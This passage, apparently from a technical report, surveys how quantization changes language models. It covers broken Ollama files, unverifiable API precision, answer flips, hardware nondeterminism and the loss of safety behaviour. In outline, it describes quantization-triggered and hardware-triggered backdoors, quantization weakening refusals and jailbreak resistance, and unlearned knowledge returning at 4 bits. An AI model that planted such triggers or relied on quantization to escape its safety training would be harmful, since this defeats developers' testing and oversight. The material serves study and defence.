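Model makers don't necessarily review conversions that others offer them, either. Hugging Face has a tool that repackages models in a safer file format and sends the result to the owner for approval. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that most owners ignored these requests. The tool does not quantize the models, so its output should be easier to approve than a 4-bit conversion.

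Many quantized models run on servers that their users manage themselves. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,012 self-hosted language-model services that anyone on the internet could reach, 35% of them in the United States and 18% in China. Nearly half (155,423) ran Ollama, a popular program that uses llama.cpp (Patodiya, *Broken on Arrival*, 2026). The count leaves out machines behind a firewall, which probably include most home computers, and it covers some services that run full-precision models.

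Professionals also rely on quantized models. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyze the attack code, but the models' safeguards blocked the request. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with a quantized version of the open model GLM-5.2, according to The AI Wire.

### The Ollama census

Ollama has its own library of ready-made models, and each downloadable version has a name called a *tag*. In August 2026, Patodiya tested every tag in 15 model families that met four conditions: the model followed instructions, it could write code, its tag included the format, and its file was no larger than 8 GB. Of the 305 files that qualified, 291 were quantized and 14 were 16-bit originals.

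Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python tasks that 23 working models had all solved. He marked a file as a suspect if it solved at most two and higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. Patodiya then tested the suspects on all 164 tasks in HumanEval+, a standard programming benchmark, and called a file non-functional if it solved fewer than 10% of them.

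Seven files, or 2.3%, were non-functional. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion weights, and they made up about one in seven of the library's 48 files of that kind.

The broken files loaded normally and produced text at the usual speed. When asked to write a function that returns the length of a string, the 2-bit Qwen file produced unrelated words. The Q3_K_M file was less obviously broken. It wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what the function does, but no code after that.

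Patodiya then checked whether conversion had gone wrong. The files' metadata had no record of an importance matrix, which suggested that the converter had not used calibration data. Patodiya downloaded the original weights for five of the seven files, quantized them the same way and compared the results. All five library files matched the rebuilt versions exactly, in all 434 tensors for each Qwen file and all 197 for Phi-3.5-mini. The Phi match required an older setting, because current llama.cpp gives 32 of that model's tensors more bits. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights are behind a license form.

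The five files were therefore neither corrupted nor altered. An earlier version of the study called them defective because Patodiya had compared them with another publisher's files, which used calibration. A reader who reproduced one of the failures suggested that calibration might explain the difference.

#### Why an exact conversion can fail

With 2 or 3 bits, a weight has only four or eight possible codes, so the errors are large and it matters a great deal which weights have the largest ones. Without calibration data, llama.cpp searches for scales that keep the restored weights close to the originals. But an error's effect on a layer's output also depends on the activation that multiplies the weight.

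Suppose two weights of similar size meet activations of 20 and 1, and the quantizer can choose between two scales. The first scale gives both weights an error of 0.05. The second gives them errors of 0.01 and 0.09. The first has the smaller total squared error, 0.0050 compared with 0.0082, so a search that looks only at the weights prefers it. The error in the layer's output can be as large as:

first scale: 20 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 1.05

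second scale: 20 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.29

An importance matrix records that the first activation is usually large, so a search that uses it would choose the second scale.

Patodiya requantized the models with importance matrices calculated from Wikipedia text and from Python code. The table shows how many of the 164 HumanEval+ tasks each model solved. Some of the calibrated results come from another publisher's files.

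| Model and format | Ollama's file | With an importance matrix | Ollama's 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 132 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Q2_K | 0 | 34–37 | 74 |

The Qwen comparison isolates the effect of the importance matrix better than the Phi-3.5-mini one, because nothing else changed. For Phi-3.5-mini, giving the 32 tensors more bits alone raised the score from 0 to 21, and the importance matrix then raised it to 37.

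Calibration does not fully explain the results. The calibrated 2-bit Qwen file did better than the calibrated 3-bit ones, and Patodiya could not find out why. Supplying an importance matrix also changes how llama.cpp searches for the scales, so some of the improvement may come from the different search. The same uncalibrated recipe worked on Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from the same family. Its 2-bit to 3-bit files solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks, although on 49 other tasks the 2-bit file solved only 10, compared with 28 for a 4-bit one.

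File size was also a poor warning sign. An uncalibrated 4-bit file of the 3B model takes up 1.8 GB and passed all 15 tasks, while the Q3_K_L file takes up 1.7 GB and passed none. llama.cpp requires an importance matrix for its lowest-bit formats, but not for Q2_K and Q3_K. Someone converting a model can therefore follow the tool's rules and publish a useless file without seeing an error.

#### How easily a test would catch this

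Measuring perplexity would have exposed all five of the rebuilt failures. The 2-bit Qwen file had a perplexity of 66,391 on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.5 for the 16-bit original and 12.1 for the 4-bit version. The other four scored at least 27 times as high as their originals. But perplexity is a poor guide to how well a damaged file works. The calibrated Q3_K_M file had about six times the original's perplexity and still solved 76 tasks.

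The 15-task test took a median of 30 seconds per file on one gaming GPU, but Ollama's library pages had no record of such a test and no warning about the failures. Ollama was still distributing the same five files in October 2026.

This part of the library contains at least seven failures. Patodiya tested 66 of the passing files further, and all of them worked, but a sample of that size cannot rule out up to 22 missed failures. The method also cannot catch a model whose higher-precision versions fail too. For example, each of the 12 files of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, including the 16-bit one, solved six or fewer of the 15 tasks. These files lack a label that specifies how llama.cpp should split text into tokens. The developers of llama.cpp fixed the underlying problem in 2024, but 26 of the 305 files still lack the label. The other 14 files without the label work, so Patodiya left the cause of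 the DeepSeek failures open.

A conversion can lose a model's *chat template* as well as precision. The template marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Patodiya tested 22 popular community files from Hugging Face, and 20 of them worked. The other two, versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, lacked the template. Ollama substituted a generic one, and the models went on to invent further turns of the conversation. Supplying the right template, without changing the weights, raised their scores from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101 out of 164.

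Trying several downloads of a model is also weak confirmation of a result, because they can all contain the same weights. The broken Phi-3.5-mini file was byte-identical to two files on Hugging Face from publishers with unrelated names, and had the same weights as a third. A user who tried all four might have concluded that Phi-3.5-mini doesn't work in 2 bits.

### Quantizing while loading

Some users quantize models themselves instead of downloading someone else's conversion. Hugging Face's Transformers library can convert a model's 16-bit weights to NF4 or LLM.int8() as it loads them, and vLLM can do the same with FP8. None of these methods needs calibration data, so the user only has to change a setting. The user still downloads the full 16-bit weights, but the model takes up less memory once loaded.

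The user now has to trust only the software, not a converter. But the quantized weights exist only while the program is running, so others have no published file to examine. Published results for the same model and method are still a good guide if the software versions match. Otherwise, the user has to rely on the maker's scores for the 16-bit model and any tests they run themselves.

### Compiling for a device

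An engineer who puts a model into a phone, a camera or a car usually uses a toolkit for that hardware. Google's LiteRT is mainly for phones and small devices, OpenVINO for Intel's chips, TensorRT for NVIDIA's GPUs and Vitis AI for AMD's FPGAs. The toolkit typically reads the trained model, merges operations that the chip can do in one step, uses calibration data to set the scales for the activations, and produces a version for the target chip. TensorRT also times several kernels on the GPU and keeps the fastest, so two builds of the same model may not calculate in exactly the same way.

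Testing is usually more thorough on this route because the model performs a single task. Someone building a camera that recognizes road signs has labeled pictures of road signs and can compare the original and compiled models' accuracy on them. With OpenVINO, the engineer can set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and the software restores higher precision in the layers where quantization reduces accuracy most, until the drop is within that limit. On an FPGA, a failed test can mean designing a new circuit.

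An average score can still hide conversion errors on unusual inputs. Many toolkits read models in an exchange format called ONNX, and converters to that format have bugs. Jajal and colleagues, cited by Patodiya, found that about a third of reported converter failures produced a model whose outputs differed from the original's. Openja and colleagues, also cited by Patodiya, found that converted models kept their accuracy, but those converted to Apple's Core ML format were easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs than the ONNX versions.

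### API providers

Customers who use an open model through an API don't see the weights the provider runs. The provider can serve the model at any precision and change that precision at any time. Quantization saves the provider money by letting each GPU serve more customers at once. Some providers disclose the precision they use. OpenRouter, a marketplace for these services, lets customers filter providers by declared precision, with "unknown" as one of the options.

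Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed *model equality testing* to check such services from outside. The tester runs the maker's released weights on a trusted machine, sends the same prompts to the API and collects several answers to each prompt from both. Language models choose words partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers. The test therefore measures how much the overall patterns in the two sets of answers differ, then shuffles answers between the sets many times and measures the difference after each shuffle. If the original difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the two sets probably came from different models.

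With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best version of the test detected altered models about 77% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. Quantization could explain the mismatches, but so could a different chat template or a software bug.

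Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to some prompt 50% of the time and the quantized version 40% of the time. Telling them apart reliably takes about 400 answers from each. If the provider sends only a tenth of its traffic to the quantized version, the rate of "yes" answers falls only to 49%, and the tester needs about 40,000 answers from each. Cai and colleagues found checks based on outputs unreliable both when the provider serves a quantized model and when it replaces the model for only some requests. Checks that use the probabilities the model assigns to each token are more sensitive, but many APIs don't reveal them.

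Moonshot tests other companies' services directly with its *Kimi Vendor Verifier*. The first version, from 2025, sent the same requests to Moonshot's own API and to other providers. It compared how often the model called an outside tool, such as a search engine, and whether its instructions to the tool were correctly formatted. Some providers' versions made far more formatting errors than Moonshot's. The tests measure behavior that customers would notice and care about, but they cover only one family of models. A dishonest provider could also recognize the published test requests and send them to an unaltered copy of the model.

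Moonshot releases its recent Kimi models in low precision, so the correct reference for them is a low-precision model. A provider that converts the released weights to another 4-bit format to suit its chips can truthfully advertise 4-bit Kimi, even though its weights differ from Moonshot's.

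## Why the tested model can differ from the one that runs

The *deployment gap* is the difference in behavior between the version of a model that its developer tested and the version that runs. It differs from rounding error, which is a change in the weights, because rounding can change every weight without changing a single answer. It is also distinct from accuracy loss, a change in the average score, which can stay the same even when many answers change.

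### Many originals for one quantized model

Rounding discards information, so different full-precision models can turn into the same quantized model. With a scale of 0.2, every weight between 0.5 and 0.7 is stored as the code 3 and decoded as 0.6, and every weight between −0.3 and −0.1 is stored as −1 and decoded as −0.2. About 50 BF16 values round to 0.6 and about 200 round to −0.2, so roughly 10,000 pairs of weights become the same pair, and each additional weight multiplies that number.

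Suppose a tiny model multiplies three numbers by three weights, adds the products and flags the input if the sum is above 0.3. The third weight is 1.40, which sets the quantization scale at 1.40 / 7 = 0.2. For the input 1, 1, 0, the third weight contributes nothing, so the sum is the first two weights added together.

| | First two weights | Sum | Flagged? | Quantized weights | Quantized sum | Flagged? |
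|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.52, −0.28 | 0.24 | No | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.68, −0.12 | 0.56 | Yes | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.4 | Yes |

Quantization changes Model A's answer but not Model B's, although the two quantized models are identical. Pairs of weights that round to these codes can have original sums anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Quantization changes the answer only for pairs with a sum below 0.3, which would be one pair in eight if the weights were spread evenly over their intervals.

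Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, state the general version. They define a model's *quantization behavioral equivalence class* as the set of all full-precision models that a given quantization method Q turns into the same quantized model:

class of M = all models M′ for which Q(M′) = Q(M)

The name is a little misleading, because the members are only guaranteed to be equivalent after quantization. Dardini and colleagues prove that two members of such a class can behave differently at full precision. They pick a weight that affects the model's output scores for some input and vary it within its interval, keeping the other weights fixed. The codes stay the same, but the scores change. If the two highest scores are close enough, the model's answer changes too.

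Formats with evenly spaced values have intervals of equal width, while NF4's intervals are narrowest near zero. GPTQ corrects for errors as it quantizes, so it doesn't give each weight a fixed interval, but it also maps many different original models to the same quantized model.

If two models behave differently but have the same quantized version, that version cannot match both of them. A test at full precision therefore cannot by itself certify the quantized model. The proposition doesn't show that large changes are common, because two models count as behaving differently even if a single score for one input differs only in the tenth decimal place. An attacker can search among models with the same quantized version for the rare ones that differ badly, as Dardini and colleagues also demonstrated, but ordinary rounding involves no such search.

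### The smallest change that alters an answer

A model's answer changes when its highest score drops below the runner-up. The gap between those two scores is the *margin*. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked out how far the weights must move to close it. For one input and one layer, there is an exact formula, provided that the calculations after that layer can be reversed near that input:

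smallest weight change = required change in the layer's output / size of the layer's input

Here the size of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, the input 1, 1, 0 has a size of about 1.41. Model A's sum must rise by 0.06 to reach the threshold, so the smallest weight change that could achieve this has a size of 0.06 / 1.41, or about 0.042. Quantization moved its first two weights by 0.08 each, a change of size 0.113. Model B's sum would have to fall by 0.26, which takes a weight change of size 0.184 or more, but quantization changed its weights by only 0.113.

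Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a small five-layer network. The calculated minimum change ranged from 0.104 in the fourth layer to 0.421 in the first. They then trained each layer separately to change the answer. No change below the minimum succeeded, but a change of 0.110 in the fourth layer did.

When several layers change at once, there is only a lower limit:

smallest weight change ≥ margin / (√2 × sensitivity)

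The sensitivity is the most the scores can change per unit of weight change. For one image and ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated sensitivity about 564, so the limit was about 0.0032. Evans and Tanner had trained this network to misbehave when pruned. Pruning 10% of the weights changed them by 0.0020, which is below the limit, and the answer stayed the same, as predicted. The answer first changed when they pruned 17%, which changed the weights by 0.091, almost 30 times the limit.

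This limit is too conservative to certify most quantized models, because quantization moves nearly every weight. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. If rounding moved each by only 0.0001, the total change would be about 0.33, a hundred times the limit. Past the limit, an answer may or may not change, so experiments are needed to find how many do. The formula does explain why answers with small margins are the most fragile.

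### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Its quantized version gets 60 of those wrong but correctly answers 60 that the original got wrong. Both versions score 70%, although 120 answers changed between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these changes *flips* in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks, mostly with Llama 2 and Yi models, which are now old. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the flip figures by a further 20% to 40%.

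The gains and losses nearly cancel because models tend to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of Llama 2 70B's correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect answers became correct, which made up for correct answers that were lost.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since tokens that become more likely offset tokens that become less likely. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the two models' probabilities differ at each token, so opposite changes don't cancel. They accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use. Accuracy is much less informative when particular answers matter, such as refusals of dangerous requests.

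Newer conversions change fewer answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) draws 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records of individual answers. The table gives the median for each of the two sources.

| Source | Comparisons | Results that flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversions of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
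| Neural Magic and Red Hat conversions of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

In both groups, the typical share of flips was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original got right and got 34 right that the original missed. These are the comparisons that people happened to publish, so they don't show how quantized models behave on average.

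Many benchmarks are also too small to support a claim that two versions are equivalent. Singh calculates that, at the rate of flips typical for MMLU, it takes at least 2,164 questions to show that two models are within 2 points of each other. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, compared NF4 and 16-bit versions of four models on 500 questions per benchmark. They had not kept the individual answers, so the flip rate has to be assumed. If it is 10%, a test of that size reliably detects only differences of about 4 points or more. The largest difference they measured was 3.2 points.

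Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would count as negligible, or with the individual benchmark answers behind it. Readers therefore cannot check the claims, though they may well be true.

Even the choice between two quantization methods can depend on chance. Singh quantized models with GPTQ and AWQ using five sets of calibration samples, with both methods given the same set each time. In five of eight comparisons, changing the set reversed which method scored higher.

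### Models released only in 4 bits

OpenAI evaluated and released its gpt-oss models in the same MXFP4 format, so quantization does not make the model that runs differ from the one tested unless someone changes the weights again.

Converting MXFP4 weights to another 4-bit format, such as Q4_K, changes many of them, because the two formats represent different sets of values. Expanding the weights to BF16 for a chip without 4-bit arithmetic is safer, because BF16 can represent the MXFP4 values exactly.

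If a maker tested a 16-bit model privately and published only a 4-bit version, there would be a deployment gap, but outsiders couldn't count the flips without the original. They could still test the 4-bit model directly for accuracy, refusals and other behavior, which is more useful than a flip count for someone deciding whether to use the model.

### One file on two chips

Identical weights can also give different outputs, because computers round during arithmetic, so the order of operations affects the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, where the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives a sum that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives a sum that also rounds down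 to 1.

Different chips split up long sums in different ways, so their results can differ slightly. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation whose exact answer is 1 on two NVIDIA GPUs. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the H100 returned 0.99999905. Such differences rarely change an image classifier's prediction unless an attacker has prepared the model so that they do.

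A language model is more exposed because it makes a new choice at every token, and each choice affects the rest of the text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong et al., 2026) tested three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using the same BF16 weights and software and always choosing the most likely token. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. At about 1% of positions, the top token was no more than 1.1 times as likely as the second most likely one. Switching GPUs typically shifted that ratio by about 6.5%, so an answer of several hundred tokens had several chances to diverge.

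Different text often leads to the same final answer, but not always. Yuan and colleagues tested one 7-billion-weight reasoning model in 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three answers. On a set of 500 problems, it was 1 point. Doing the arithmetic in FP32 almost eliminated the variation, but it cannot restore the precision that quantization has already removed from the weights.

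Some flips that look like effects of quantization may therefore come from the hardware or the batch size. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which measures how compression changes a model's decisions, reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and input orders and uses the flips in those runs as a baseline for judging the compressed versions.

#### Cases with quantized models

The clearest documented case of one quantized file giving different answers on different hardware comes from a developer's blog post, *Same weights, same prompt, different triage level*. The developer's prototype used a 4-bit version of Google's medical model MedGemma to sort emergency patients by urgency. It put a patient with a kidney stone in category 3, the expected answer, when run on a laptop GPU, but in the more urgent category 2 on a cloud CPU. The file, prompt and settings were the same, and the model always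 chose the most likely token.

This was one of 17 invented test cases. The developer did not record the scores that would show where the two runs diverged, so rounding at a near-tie is a likely but unconfirmed explanation. The developer now treats the chip and the software as part of the model's version and plans to compare outputs across machines.

In a similar case, a user of the translation software OpenNMT reported in the forum thread *Difference between GPU and CPU translation* that the same model translated "We go" into Marathi differently on a CPU and a GPU. The user concluded that the difference appeared when the software loaded the model in INT8.

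Faulty software can cause much larger differences than rounding. *INT8 Tensor Core corruption on Turing sm_75 cuBLAS llama.cpp BPE tokenizer*, a report on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes a 5-bit GGUF version of Llama 3.1 8B that answered "Hello" normally on an Ampere GPU but produced only question marks on an older Turing GPU.

#### Changes in software

Updating the software can change a model's output even on the same chip. *TOPLOC* (2025), which presents a method for checking which model a remote server ran, reports that the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, determines which kernels perform the calculations, and that different kernels can give slightly different results.

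Anthropic had a more serious problem with Claude, which it runs on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that its TPU software sometimes discarded the most likely token. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler had moved some operations to FP32, and the most likely token could differ between the two formats. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

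In August 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate compiler bug that returned completely wrong tokens for certain batch sizes. The code that reproduced the bug on TPUs gave correct results on CPUs. Users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

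## Safety behaviour lost without an attacker

*Safety drift* is an unintended change in a model's refusals, bias or other safety behavior caused by quantization. Researchers usually measure it by sending the same harmful requests to the original and quantized models and counting how many each complies with. Some studies find no change. In others, a model that refused almost all harmful requests complies with two in five after quantization. Average benchmark scores can stay level despite these changes because gains and losses cancel out.

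### Why rounding can weaken refusals

Methods such as GPTQ minimize *reconstruction error*, the squared difference between a layer's output before and after rounding. Reconstruction error does not measure whether the model's answer changes. A small error can turn a refusal into compliance if the model was almost equally likely to do either, while a larger error may leave a confident factual answer unchanged.

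Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (PTQ is post-training quantization), showed that a smaller error does not guarantee a safer model. They quantized the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, tuning the same procedure toward different goals. The version tuned for the smallest squared error had an error of 0.437 and scored 57.2 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. A version tuned partly for safety had a larger error, 0.456, but scored 60.1. The original model scored 62.6. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original scored 68.3% and both 4-bit versions scored between 62% and 63%. General knowledge fell at least as much as safety, so the experiment doesn't show that safety is more fragile than other abilities.

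*Aligned but Fragile* by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provides better evidence for that. Safety training usually comes late and changes the weights relatively little, so rounding might disturb it more easily than abilities learned earlier. Quantizing the weights of Llama 3 8B to 4 bits raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 10.7% to 21.0%, while its average accuracy on 11 general tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the original weights. The mildest noise they tried raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4, compared with 9.0 for quantization, but it raised the share of harmful requests carried out only to 14.7%. Quantization also produced more harmful answers than this noise under two other ways of grading them. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well a model still refuses harmful requests.

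### Measurements that disagree

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama 2 7B complied with harmful requests before and after quantization. The unquantized model complied with 0.3% of them. Four 4-bit versions complied with 16.9% to 42.4%, even when the quantization methods that need training examples received only harmless ones.

Rounding probably explains only part of this. Three of the four methods also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. One of them, QLoRA, trains a small add-on to a quantized model. Its 8-bit and 4-bit versions complied with 41.7% and 42.3% of requests, a difference of only 0.6 percentage points even though 8-bit steps are much finer. Rounding had a larger effect below 4 bits, where compliance rose to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits.

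The fourth method, AWQ, involves no fine-tuning. Its 42.4% comes from a test that tries to draw out harmful answers by changing how the model randomly samples words. The unquantized model already complied with 25.1% of requests at the same setting. Across six such settings, 4-bit AWQ added between 4.5 and 17.3 percentage points. 8-bit AWQ added almost as much, which is unexpected given other studies of 8-bit models. Some other difference between the test runs may have contributed.

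In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested five quantization methods without fine-tuning. Most changes in English were small. Some methods reduced a model's preference for stereotypes, while others increased it. Models quantized with FP8 and LLM.int8(), the two methods that choose activation scales as the model runs, stayed closest to the originals overall.

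Two studies report different results even for the same model, Qwen3-4B. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found more harmful answers from an INT4 version and fewer from an AWQ version. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found no change in harmful answers from an NF4 version, and slightly more refusals.

| Study | Model | 4-bit method | Harmful requests carried out, original → quantized |
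|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | QLoRA, with fine-tuning | 0.3% → 42.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 4-bit weights | 10.7% → 21.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | INT4 | 14.7% → 19.0% |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AWQ | 14.7% → 11.0% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | NF4 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | NF4 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
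| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 9.7% → 11.0% |
| Al Hakim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | 9.7% → 9.0% |

Chance may explain some of the disagreement over Qwen3-4B, since the rise from 14.7% to 19.0% is 13 more answers out of 300. The increase in compliance with requests to deceive is harder to attribute to chance. The INT4 version complied with 53.7% of these requests, compared with 42.7% for the original, a difference of 33 answers.

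The requests also differed. Prosvirnin and colleagues used only clearly forbidden ones, while the deception test, where Agnihotri and colleagues found the largest change, includes morally gray cases. A model's answers in those cases are likely to have smaller margins, which makes them easier for rounding to change.

The measured share of harmful answers also depends on the grader. When Agnihotri and colleagues used another grader for a second experiment on the same benchmark, the unquantized model's share was 35.9% instead of 14.7%. This 21-point gap is about twice the largest change they found from quantization alone on this model, the 11-point rise on the deception test. The INT4 version's share of harmful answers was 44.1% with the second grader, so it was rated less safe than the original with both graders.

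#### Nonsense counted as harm

A badly damaged model can look dangerous because automatic graders count its nonsense as compliance. At INT4, Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfill 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7% before quantization. But 42% of its answers were repetitive loops, compared with 3% before. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, Gemma 7B produced only invalid or irrelevant text after it was quantized with SmoothQuant, yet the graders marked all its answers on two benchmarks as harmful.

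Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench fell from 76.5% to 34.7% after GPTQ, but the model carried out hardly any more harmful requests. A model that can no longer pick the right letter may still refuse a harmful request. Wee and colleagues' results therefore call for caution, because they rest mainly on SafetyBench.

#### Other languages and other attacks

Safety tests run only in English can miss the largest losses. After GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic. Qwen2.5 7B lost almost nothing in English but 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. Al Hakim and colleagues put meaningless answers in a separate category, so some of the safe answers may have been replaced by gibberish rather than by help with harmful requests.

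The effect of quantization also depends on the kind of attack. According to their review of earlier work, Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around refusals) better when the attacker had prepared the prompts on a different model, but worse when the attack was direct. A prompt tuned closely to one set of weights may stop working when those weights change. Kumar and colleagues also found that moderate quantization could improve resistance to jailbreaks, but that heavier quantization reduced it.

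Prosvirnin and colleagues looked for damage not yet visible in a model's answers. Their method estimates which words a model is closest to producing just before it starts its answer. Quantized to NF4, Qwen3-4B still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but words associated with complying became somewhat more common for the harmful ones. This could be an early warning, but it could also mean little, because polite refusals use many of the same words. Gemma 2 9B showed much more of this vocabulary at full precision, yet it gave the fewest harmful answers of the six models tested.

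### Invented package names

Quantization can also make a coding assistant less safe to use. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that do not exist. An attacker who notices a frequently invented name can register it and upload malicious code, and programmers who follow the model's advice will then install that code.

*Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen coding models of five sizes by asking them for commands to install packages in the programming language Go. On tasks taken from the question site Stack Overflow, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, invented 40.6% of its package names at full precision, 43.0% at 8 bits and 96.1% at 4 bits. The 7-billion-weight model seemed to improve, with the share of invented names falling from 34.0% at full precision to 10.2% at 4 bits.

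That improvement is hard to interpret because the 4-bit model named only 1,655 packages, down from 4,185. On prompts based on a list of real Go packages, its rate of invented names instead rose from 51% at 8 bits to 60% at 4 bits. Among the real packages it recommended on the Stack Overflow tasks, the share with known security flaws rose from 12.9% to 19.6%.

These rates overstate the opportunity for attackers. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its web address did not respond, but Go can still download some of these packages. Some invented names were file paths or other text that an attacker could hardly register, because they were not web addresses. For the 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights, these made up roughly half of the invented names on the Stack Overflow tasks and about a sixth on the prompts based on real packages. Invented GitHub addresses are more dangerous,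 because anyone can open a GitHub account under an unused name.

### Forgotten knowledge that returns

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to forget particular material, such as private data or copyrighted text. Quantization can reverse it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to spare the model's other abilities. The treated models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Wee and colleagues cite the result as a further sign that a quantized model can have low reconstruction error and still lose what it learned in later training.

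These unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging other abilities, and coarse rounding can erase such small changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.66. With 4-bit steps of 0.2, both values round to 0.6, so the change disappears. If this happens to most weights, quantizing the treated model gives almost the same result as quantizing the original. With 8-bit codes covering the same range, the steps are about 0.011 and the two values round to 0.617 and 0.661, so most of the change survives.

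A developer could therefore test an unlearned model, find the material gone and release it. Users could then recover the material, even unintentionally, by loading the model in 4 bits.

Zhang and colleagues address this by making larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most closely tied to the unwanted material. Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, changed the training algorithm instead and found that unlearning often lasts better when the algorithm uses cruder information about how to adjust the weights. Larger or less precise changes are also more likely to damage the abilities the developer wants to keep.

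Quantization can leave a late change to a model almost intact. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B edited to remove its refusals. It gave harmful answers to 90.4% of forbidden requests at full precision and 87.5% with NF4.

### Does quantization protect image classifiers?

An *adversarial input* is one that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, such as a photograph of a stop sign with changes too small for people to notice. Rounding seems like it should make these attacks harder, because two slightly different activations often round to the same value. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) proposed that networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1 have the added benefit of being robust to some attacks.

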